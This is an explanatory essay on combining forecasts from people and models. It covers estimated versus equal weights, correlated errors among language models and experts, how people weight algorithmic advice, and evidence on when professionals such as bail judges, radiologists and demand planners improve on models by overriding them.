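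Estimating the weights can easily add more error than the best weights would remove. If two forecasts have typical errors of 10 and 11 with a correlation of 0.8, the best weights reduce the error only from 9.96 with a simple average to 9.84. A hospital that estimated the weights from ten past weeks would have a typical error of about 10.4, worse than using the better forecast alone. It would need about 40 weeks of stable, normally distributed errors just to match the simple average. The problem is worse when correlations are high, which seems to be common among economic forecasts, because estimates of how errors move together are then particularly unstable (Clemen and Winkler, 1986). Claeskens and colleagues quote advice from Smith and Wallis that anyone who estimates weights should ignore the correlations and use only each forecaster's own accuracy.

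With enough data, combining forecasts using estimated weights can work better than simple averaging. Peng and colleagues fitted weights for each pair of language models on roughly 500 or more ForecastBench questions and tested them on others. In each group of models, they checked whether pairs of weaker models could match the group's best one. With fitted weights, 28% of the 1,121 pairs did, compared with 6% with simple averages. The weights did not have to add up to 100%, so they could also scale down forecasts that were generally too high, but the researchers found that recalibrating individual models did not generally explain the gains. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model helped little.

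Simple averages also fail when one source is much better than the rest. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a tournament on forecasting the success of new ventures, the best human and the best language model combined did worse than the model alone, and so did every larger group. But the researchers could identify the best model only after seeing the results. A user without good evidence about which source is best is usually safer with equal weights.

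### Several models that agree

If three models give a user similar answers, the more strongly their errors are correlated, the less their agreement should add to her confidence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If n forecasts have equal error variances and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts.

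| Error correlation | 3 forecasts are worth | 10 forecasts are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit is 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand forecasts are worth no more than two independent ones.

Models of the COVID-19 epidemic came close to the bottom row. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) sorted 58 models that forecast American case numbers into 20 clusters and found 14 of them in a single cluster with an average error correlation of 0.86. By the formula, those 14 were equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. In an example from the same study, combining models improved accuracy by 34%, whereas combining unbiased models with unrelated errors would have improved it by 97%. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected wave of infections causes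 errors in every model at once.

Human experts also tend to agree with each other. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They treat an expert's opinion as a weighted sum of the available facts plus random error. In this model, experts resemble each other more when the facts are themselves correlated, when they give those facts similar weights, and when they make fewer random errors. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a source, because it may come from random error. A doctor who guesses at random would have a low correlation with her colleagues, but her opinion would add no useful information.

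The best forecast to add to an average is accurate and differs from the forecasts already in it. The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, which measures how much they disagree. Suppose two models give 60% and 80% to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower by 0.01, the variance of the two forecasts.

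*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts from five language models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike that either could replace the other. The test used only 113 questions, and the researchers, who work for a forecasting company, chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it. They consider the ranking more reliable than the exact figures.

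### "The Oracle's Fingerprint"

Asking several language models for a forecast may add little information, because their errors can be strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known, and calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect a single forecaster with some noise. By the formula above, they were worth about 1.2 independent sources. Spiro reports 1.3, which is the value the formula approaches as more such models are added.

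The models shared at least one fault, which was that all three overestimated the chance that events would happen. They did so by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points. But the correlation of 0.77 between their errors is weaker evidence of shared faults than it looks, because each error is measured against the same outcome. Any forecast between 0% and 100% is too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so the models' errors tend to rise and fall together. If one forecaster always gives 50% and another always gives 30%, their errors are perfectly correlated, even though neither has any information about individual questions.

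The same effect appears with skilled forecasters. The errors of the two readmission forecasters who gave 60% or 10% have a correlation of 0.71, even though their evidence was conditionally independent. For calibrated forecasters of equal skill with such evidence, this correlation always equals each forecaster's Brier score divided by the score from forecasting the base rate, here 0.15/0.21. The formula would therefore count these two as only 1.2 independent sources. That figure accurately reflects how little a simple average gains, because averaging cannot remove the part of each error that comes from chance in the outcome. But it badly understates how much the two forecasters know between them, as the larger gain from Bayes' rule shows.

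Spiro's models were not calibrated and answered different questions, so 0.71 is not the figure that independent models would have produced there. It does show that models can have a correlation near 0.77 without sharing much information or many biases. A better test would measure the correlation separately for questions where the event happened and questions where it did not. Conditionally independent forecasters would show no correlation in either group. Spiro does not report this test and instead compares the models with human crowds. The paper says that errors in human crowds usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

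The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also several generations behind today's systems, and they worked from only a question and a short background text. Leading systems now search for information, which could make their forecasts more or less alike. Newer evidence suggests that the basic concern remains. Aitchison and colleagues found highly correlated forecasts among more recent models, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which more capable models had more highly correlated errors.

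Spiro also examined whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for this, Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it provides little evidence either way. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters, who may be less inclined than most people to copy a chatbot.

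### Finding out what a source adds

A track record can show whether a source adds anything to a user's other sources, provided she examines them together. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared and combined an AI system's forecasts with prediction-market prices. On heavily traded markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the price, but a combination that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. On ForecastBench, where the system was more accurate than the price, adding the price did not help. So adding a less accurate source can improve a forecast, but it doesn't always, even when the source is a respected one.

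Past disagreements between a model and other sources are especially informative. *TimeSeek* (2026) examined cases in which a Claude model's forecast differed from a market price by more than 20 points. The model did better than the market in 81% of the 68 cases where the price was close to 50%, but in only 20% of the 81 cases where the price was close to 0% or 100%. Traders may know little when a price is near 50%, so the model can add something, but a price near 0% or 100% often means that they have information the model lacks.

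Most hospitals have no such record for a doctor, a nurse and a model judging the same patients. The doctor can still ask what information each source draws on that the others do not. If a second model trained on the same files also gives 50%, she has learned almost nothing new, even if its Brier score is excellent. The nurse who spoke to the daughter may have no track record, but her news can raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

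## How much weight do people give to a model's forecast?

People usually form their own view and then adjust it partway towards the model's forecast, or they refuse to use the model at all. Few use a formula to combine forecasts. Psychologists and economists have measured how far people adjust their views and what makes them refuse.

### Weight on advice

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats next week. A model forecasts 140, and she revises her estimate to 110. Her estimate and the model's differed by 40 coats, and she moved hers by 10, so her weight on advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the model, and 1 would mean she adopted its forecast.

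The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the advice is. If it comes from one randomly chosen person, the best weight is generally 0.5. People usually give advice a weight of only 0.30–0.35, according to earlier research cited in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019).

Weight on advice measures influence, not good judgement. The doctor in the previous section put a patient's chance of returning at 43% and the model put it at 50%, but the correct answer was 75% because the two had separate evidence. To reach 75%, she would have needed a weight on advice of about 4.5. Researchers commonly count any weight above 1 as 1, so in their data she would look like someone who had copied the model. Averages can also be ambiguous, since an average weight of 0.45 could mean that everyone moved 45% of the way to the advice, or that 45% of people adopted it and the rest ignored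 it.

### People who have seen the model err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play the part of business-school admissions officers. Their task was to forecast how past applicants had ranked among their classmates, using facts such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Some participants first saw 15 outcomes alongside their own forecasts, the model's or both, while a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the actual rank.

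Participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. The same pattern appeared when people forecast how US states ranked for airline passengers, a task in which their average error was nearly twice the model's. It also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Among people who had seen the model win, the effect was unclear in one of the two airline studies but clear in the larger repeat, which had 1,036 participants.

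Participants who saw both sets of results learned that the model was off by 23 percentiles on average and that their own forecasts were off by about 27. They had good reason to think less of the model, but they did not lose confidence in their own forecasting, even though their errors were larger. Their average confidence in the model was 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 in the control group, while their confidence in themselves was 2.7, the same as the control group's. Most people who were equally confident in the model and themselves chose the human forecasts.

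### People who have not

Logg and colleagues gave people advice without showing them how accurate it had been. In most of the experiments, the advice was an average of many people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully present the same number as coming from an algorithm or from other people.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
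| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The researchers also asked 119 academics, most of them recruited through a society for the study of decision-making, to predict the result in the last row. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to human advice than to the algorithm's.

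People who prefer algorithmic advice can still use too little of it. In a further experiment, 671 participants learned that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates and that the human advice came from just one of those people. They should have adopted the algorithm's estimate almost entirely and moved halfway towards the single person's. On average, they moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way towards the person's, so they fell much further short with the algorithm.

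### Why the findings differ

The two sets of experiments found similar results for unfamiliar models. Logg and colleagues point out that, before seeing any results, Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent. The findings differ once people have watched the model make mistakes. Anyone who uses a model for long will see it make mistakes, so users could abandon it while it is still building the track record that would justify relying on it.

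The weight people give a forecast also depends on the choice they are offered. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment. Dietvorst's participants also had to hand over all ten forecasts or none, whereas someone who receives advice can adjust their estimate partway towards it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. An organisation could therefore limit the damage from bad adjustments by allowing only small ones.

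Experts seem to give less weight to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same questions to 301 online participants and 70 US national-security professionals. One was the photograph task, and the others asked for the probability of events such as Britain formally starting to leave the EU by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. With human advice, the two groups were about equally accurate.

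This is evidence that experts discount advice in general, not algorithmic advice in particular. The evidence that discounting the advice made their forecasts less accurate is weak. It comes from three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to sanctions that were imposed days before the deadline. The professionals were clearly less accurate than the amateurs when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but the evidence that the gap depended on the label is barely statistically significant.

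### A preference for being exactly right

People are also less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes are harder to predict, according to nine studies with 4,820 participants (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*). Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, which means that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between being off by 0 and being off by 1 therefore feels much larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 11.

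Suppose the model's coat forecasts are always off by 10, while the manager's are off by 1 half the time and by 25 the other half. Her average error is 13, so the model is more accurate on average. But if her displeasure grows with the square root of the error, it averages 3.0 for her own forecasts (the average of 1 and 5) and 3.2 for the model's, so she will prefer her own. In a more predictable market, the model might always be off by 1 while she is off by 0 or 9 equally often. Her displeasure then averages 1.5 for her own forecasts and 1 for the model's, so she will use the model.

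Preferring risky forecasts can be sensible when only an exact answer wins a prize, because the best choice is then the forecaster most likely to give one, however bad its other answers are. A shop that loses money on every unsold coat should not ignore those other answers. People can also be wrong about which forecaster is more likely to be nearly perfect. In the business-school experiment, average earnings would have been $1.78 out of $10 with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with the participants' own. The model was therefore within 5 percentiles about 18% of the time and the participants about 14%, so participants who chose their own forecasts reduced their chance of a near-perfect answer.

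*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) extends the idea to single-number predictions, such as tomorrow's high temperature. If people judge probabilities the same way, they could rate them even lower. The psychiatrist's 20% forecast will miss by 20 points if her patient stays safe and by 80 if he does not, so it can never look exactly right. If 20% is the correct figure, a colleague who predicts that every such patient will stay safe is exactly right four times out of five, but has a worse expected Brier score (0.20, against 0.16 for the psychiatrist).

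### The same weight in every case

Someone can have a reasonable average weight on advice and still use the model badly. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 100 for each of two coats, and the manager expects 140 for both. For the first coat she has only a hunch, which has no predictive value. For the second she knows that a television presenter has just worn it, which will add 40 sales and is not in the model's data. She should forecast 100 for the first coat and 140 for the second. If she gives the model a weight of 0.5 both times, she will forecast 120 twice and be off by 20 each time. No other constant weight would reduce her total error, because with a weight of w she misses by 40(1 − w) on the first coat and 40w on the second, which always adds up to 40.

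In an online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, whether or not they had valuable private information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naïve advice-weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Participants therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they did not, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%.

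When the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used, without showing how it worked, errors fell by 25%. In another experiment, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for their private information, and errors fell by 34%. The manager would start from the model's forecast of 100 and add 40 for the presenter, because the model lacks that information, but add nothing for her hunch.

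The first remedy, a list of the model's inputs, helps people see what the model has left out. This doesn't conflict with the Tapestry experiment, in which employees overruled a simple model because they could see how it worked. Those employees used their understanding to look for faults in the calculation, not for missing inputs.

### Radiologists and a model reading the same X-ray

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality from the X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, an AI model's probabilities, or both. The model used only the X-ray. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion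 of five experienced chest specialists.

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the model's probabilities, they moved their own 18% closer to the model's, but they became no more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so it gave them useful information that the model lacked.

On average, the model's predictions did not change radiologists' accuracy, but they improved it when the model assigned a very low probability to an abnormality and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain. Someone who correctly combined the predictions with her own assessment would not lose accuracy in this way, because she would ignore uninformative predictions.

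Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's judgements about the same patient with and without the model. They estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence on the log-odds scale, where the correct weight for each is 1. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the model's a weight of 0.26. They also behaved as if the two were independent, although both came largely from the same image.

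For example, suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and a radiologist, on her own, estimates a 30% chance that one patient has it. With the study's average weights, she would respond to the model as follows.

| Model's forecast | What it is based on | Correct estimate | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | The same shadow that she saw | 30% | 40% |
| 1% | Separate evidence | 4% | 20% |

In the first row, the model's forecast is three times the base rate, so she treats it as new evidence of disease and counts the shadow twice. In the second, she moves in the right direction but not far enough. In the first row, she also gives too little weight to the evidence, which partly offsets the double-counting. If she had still counted the shadow twice but given full weight to both the model's evidence and her own, she would have reached 62%. Simply telling radiologists to trust the model more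 could therefore make some of their judgements worse.

The real radiologists showed the same pattern. When the model gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, seeing them raised the radiologists' own estimates on average, although correctly combining the two would have lowered their estimates. Of the explanations the researchers compared, only the one that included double counting reproduced this pattern.

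This fault differs from the constant weighting in the coat example and may be harder to fix, although in both cases people fail to ask how much the model adds to what they already know. The radiologists made this error even though they had been told that the model used only the X-ray, had studied 50 examples of its output and had passed a comprehension test. Radiologists can know that the model used the same image without knowing whether its output reflects the same shadow they noticed. Bonus payments for accuracy made no significant difference either.

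Other researchers call this kind of double counting "correlation neglect". *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses it mathematically. In the paper's model, the effect of AI assistance depends partly on what the AI's information adds to the person's own, and a person who combines the two imperfectly can end up worse off.

### Language-model assistants

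A language model can discuss a forecast with its user, whereas the radiologists saw only a number. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language-model assistant to consult. They instructed one version of the assistant to reason like a superforecaster and designed another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that offered no numerical forecasts.

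Both assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. Without one question that had unusual answers, the improvement was 41% with the better assistant and 29% with the flawed one. These results do not show that bad advice is harmless, because the flawed assistant's forecasts may still have been better than most people's unaided guesses, and the control group had no number to move towards. Six questions are also too few to tell how much an assistant's quality matters.

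Language models have since become much better forecasters, so the best weight on their advice has probably risen. On ForecastBench, the typical error is about 0.37 for ordinary people and 0.31 for the best specialised systems. The formula from the previous section gives such a system a weight of about two-thirds if the correlation between its errors and people's is 0.5, and about nine-tenths if the correlation is 0.8. These weights are rough because people and systems answered different questions, but they are well above the 0.34 to 0.45 that Logg's participants gave to algorithms.

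It is less clear how much experienced forecasters now follow language models, because Spiro's study of Metaculus users was too small to answer the question.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

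A constant weight on advice would be enough to produce this last pattern. Suppose people always move 35% of the way towards a model's forecast, the typical errors are 10 and 15, and the correlation between the errors is 0.3.

| | Person's typical error | Model's typical error | Error after moving 35% towards the model | Best weight on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is better | 15 | 10 | 11.3 | 77% |
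| Person is better | 10 | 15 | 9.5 | 23% |

When the model is better, its advice reduces the person's error from 15 to 11.3, but she would have done even better by copying it. When she is better, the advice still improves her forecast, because 35% is close enough to the best weight. This may not explain every experiment, but it shows how the same habit can look like successful teamwork in one setting and stubbornness in another.

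The better of the two is also a demanding standard. Researchers know which one was better only after they have seen the results, and chance makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. A hospital choosing a policy does not know in advance which will be better. The experiments also predate today's language models, although the radiology results suggest that the problem persists when a model is more accurate than most of its users.

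If people cannot learn when to rely more or less on a model, an organisation can decide for them. Agarwal and colleagues used the model's forecast and the cost of a radiologist's time to calculate which cases a hospital should give to a radiologist alone, to the model alone, or to a radiologist with the model's help. They assigned most cases to a radiologist alone or the model alone. They would have assigned many more to radiologists with the model's help if radiologists had correctly combined the model's evidence with their own.

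## When do professionals improve on a model by overriding it?

An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The standard argument for allowing overrides is Meehl's case of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. An observer who knows about the leg should ignore a formula that gives the professor a 90% chance of going, however good the formula's record. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, gives business equivalents, such as a supply shortage or a planned promotion. The fact that prompts the override has to be missing from the model, or the forecaster will count it twice.

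A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a model, because the observer can be sure of it and it makes it almost certain that the professor will stay at home. Most of what an observer notices is much weaker evidence. The professor stays at home on 10% of Fridays, which is odds of one to nine, so evidence makes staying at home the likelier outcome only if it is more than nine times as common on those Fridays as on the others. A broken leg easily passes this test. But if the observer notices only that the professor looks tired, which is twice as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on other Fridays, the chance that he will stay at home rises to just 18%.

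Suppose an observer predicts every Friday that a man will go out, and she is right on 900 of 1,000 Fridays. If she overrides that prediction on five Fridays when he cannot walk, she is right 905 times. If she also overrides it on 50 Fridays when he looks tired, she gains nine correct predictions but loses 41, leaving 873. The weak reason loses her far more correct predictions than the strong one gains, because it comes up ten times as often.

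People see such exceptions too often partly because almost every case has something unusual about it. Feddersen's review also describes experiments in which people saw patterns in random fluctuations. Hindsight makes past events look more predictable than they were, which encourages people to trust their own foresight. Goodwin and colleagues (2011) found that participants kept acting on rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time. But in another experiment, business students quickly learned to spot false rumours.

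### Adjusting demand forecasts

Most organisations produce a statistical forecast of sales or demand and then adjust it by hand, as Fildes and colleagues noted in 2009. Feddersen summarises a later case study of a British pharmaceutical company by Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in which large downward adjustments made forecasts more accurate, while upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them less accurate on average. Such case studies often find that adjusting forecasts takes many working hours and yields only a small net improvement.

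The size of an adjustment matters as well as its direction. An adjustment reduces the average squared error only if the model's forecast would otherwise have missed in that direction by more than half the adjustment, on average. Suppose a shop manager knows that a television presenter has worn one of her coats, which will add 40 sales that the model did not predict. Raising the forecast by less than 80 improves it, but if optimism leads her to raise it by 100, she makes it worse. Even small changes made without good reason add a little error on average.

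Managers probably make a large cut to a forecast only when they know something specific, such as the loss of a customer, but they can also raise one out of hope. This may explain the pattern in the pharmaceutical company. Earlier studies of a British healthcare company by Mathews and Diamantopoulos fit this explanation. Managers there were good at choosing which forecasts to revise, and their large adjustments helped more often than their small ones, but the managers were too optimistic.

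Knowing the particular product also seems to matter. Edmundson and colleagues (1988) compared forecasters who knew both the product and the industry with those who knew only the industry, and found that only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate. Sanders and Ritzman (1992) found that experienced warehouse planners were about as accurate as a statistical forecast when demand was steady, but more accurate when it varied a lot. Volatile demand gives planners more chances to know something that past figures do not show.

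Feddersen tested whether software could discourage harmful adjustments to forecasts, using Walmart sales data and participants recruited online. Some participants saw only the forecast, while others also saw how much of it came from the trend, the weekly and yearly cycles, and special events. Seeing the components reduced harmful adjustments, perhaps because it showed people what the forecast already included. But a third group, who could adjust each component separately, made the worst adjustments.

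### Bail judges

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers 37,855 cases in which 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States decided whether to release a defendant before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest. It recommended detaining the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

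A judge might override the algorithm only because she is stricter than its designers, even if she would rank defendants by risk in the same order. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

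As with parole, nobody can observe how the people whom judges detained would have behaved if released, and the algorithm would have released some of them. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing judges. The court assigned cases almost at random among the judges who might be on duty at a given time, so those judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers could see how such defendants behave when hardly any of them are in jail.

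When no judge had released everyone in a group, the researchers estimated the group's misconduct rate by extending the trend across judges. Suppose judges who release 90% of a group see misconduct by 12% of those released, and judges who release 95% see misconduct by 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. The researchers repeated this for groups with different maximum risk scores, which let them estimate the algorithm's results at each judge's release rate.

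In a 2025 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. They estimate that releasing the 84.5% of defendants with the lowest scores would have led to misconduct by 13.8% of them, so a judge who released the same share and saw misconduct by 17% would have done about 3 points worse than the algorithm. At least 87% of judges still did worse when the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that.

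The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. If the city released everyone, total misconduct would still rise, from about 13 to about 15 cases per 100 defendants. The misconduct rate among released defendants would fall from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%, but the 17% of defendants who had been jailed would also be free.

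### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates were too noisy to identify the better judges individually, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. The better group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Even with this generous cutoff, the group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

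The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, and they used its inputs, such as criminal history, in much the same way. The researchers built a model for each group that imitated its decisions using only those inputs. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that the other information they used was helpful. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have done better to apply their usual approach to those inputs consistently and ignore everything else.

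The researchers found several differences in how the groups used this other information.

| Situation | Weaker judges, compared with better judges |
|---|---|
| Defendant had no telephone number or lived out of state | Less likely to release, although these facts predicted little |
| Report noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others | More likely to release, although these factors did predict misconduct |
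| Choice of release conditions | 10 points more likely to set cash bail, 9 points less likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions |
| Judge had recently heard a case in which a different defendant, out on release, faced a new charge of serious violence | Release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, with almost no change among better judges |

In the last row, judges treated a vivid event as if it were a broken leg. The other defendant's arrest revealed almost nothing about the person in front of the judge, and the misconduct rate did not detectably fall after judges became stricter.

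In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, while years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to. These differences are only suggestive, because the researchers could not show that any one habit caused the better results.

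### Hiring managers and child-welfare screeners

In the bail court, the number of overrides did not distinguish good judges from bad ones, so a limit on overrides would have restrained the better judges as much as the weaker ones. The number did seem to matter in a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018). According to Angelova and colleagues, the study found that managers who more often made exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse hires overall. An employer with similar results would have reason to allow fewer exceptions, although some managers might still make good ones.

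Overrides can also protect against a faulty model. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline where a software fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. The workers who screened the calls were more likely to override the wrong scores than the correct ones, according to an earlier version of the bail paper (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022). This is good evidence that the workers were not simply following the scores.

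The comparison does not show that most of the workers' overrides were right. If 5% of scores were wrong, and workers overrode 40% of the wrong scores and 15% of the correct ones, only about one override in eight would involve a wrong score. Workers might have good reasons for some of the other overrides, but the comparison cannot show whether they did. Angelova and colleagues point out that the study could not measure the overall effect on accuracy. Noticing that a score makes no sense is also easier than improving on a score that the software calculated correctly.

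### A test for expert information

A professional can be less accurate than a model and still have information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing for this by finding cases that are identical in the model's data and checking whether the professional's judgement still predicts what happens.

One study compared doctors' admission decisions with a rule for 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with a score based on nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse, and the rule would have admitted everyone who scored above 1. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only 42% turned out to need it. The rule would have made the right decision for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, but it would have missed about 2% of the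 patients who needed admission, while the doctors missed about 1%.

The researchers then paired patients who had the same nine inputs and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond those inputs, swapping should reduce errors as often as it increases them. A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed admission. This was true of 44 of the 1,000 pairs. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

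One weakness is that admission could affect the outcome. Patients counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure in hospital, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. Admitted patients may be more likely to have a procedure. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure, and because they could see which patients came back.

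Professionals' decisions may contain real information yet improve forecasts only slightly. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), sorted the same patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within groups. But adding those decisions to the forecasts reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance in a test on 724 patients.

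The doctors' judgement added most in one of the seven groups. The researchers considered a rule that left this group to the doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions. The rule would have admitted 54% of the patients who did not need admission, whereas the doctors admitted 77%. It would have admitted 97.4% of those who did need it, which is below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines. The researchers chose this rule after trying many on the same patients, so it would probably perform somewhat worse in practice.

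### Knowing something is not always enough

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) used a similar method on 500 chest X-rays. Eight models and three radiologists checked for signs of a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority view of five other radiologists counted as the correct answer. The radiologists and the models were about equally accurate. But all eight models answered "yes" for 148 of the patients, so their answers could not distinguish between these patients. The published rates imply that 106 of them had a collapsed lung and 42 did not.

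The radiologists could partly tell the two groups apart. The table shows how often each radiologist disagreed with the models about these 148 patients.

| Radiologist | Answered "no" | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Second | 49 | 20 | 29 | 41% |
| Third | 15 | 8 | 7 | 53% |

Of these patients, 28% did not have a collapsed lung. Among those the first radiologist said did not have one, the share was 51%, so her opinion was informative. But overriding the models every time she disagreed would have corrected 18 errors and made 17 new ones. Doing the same for the second radiologist would have added nine errors overall.

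After the first radiologist's "no", the patient still has a 49% chance of a collapsed lung, so the right response depends on how high the chance must be before the doctor acts. A doctor who orders further tests whenever the chance is above 20% should still order them, while one who would start a risky treatment only above 60% should now hold off. The radiologists saw the same X-rays as the models, so their advantage here came from reading the images better. The reference panel also consisted of radiologists, which may have favoured them somewhat.

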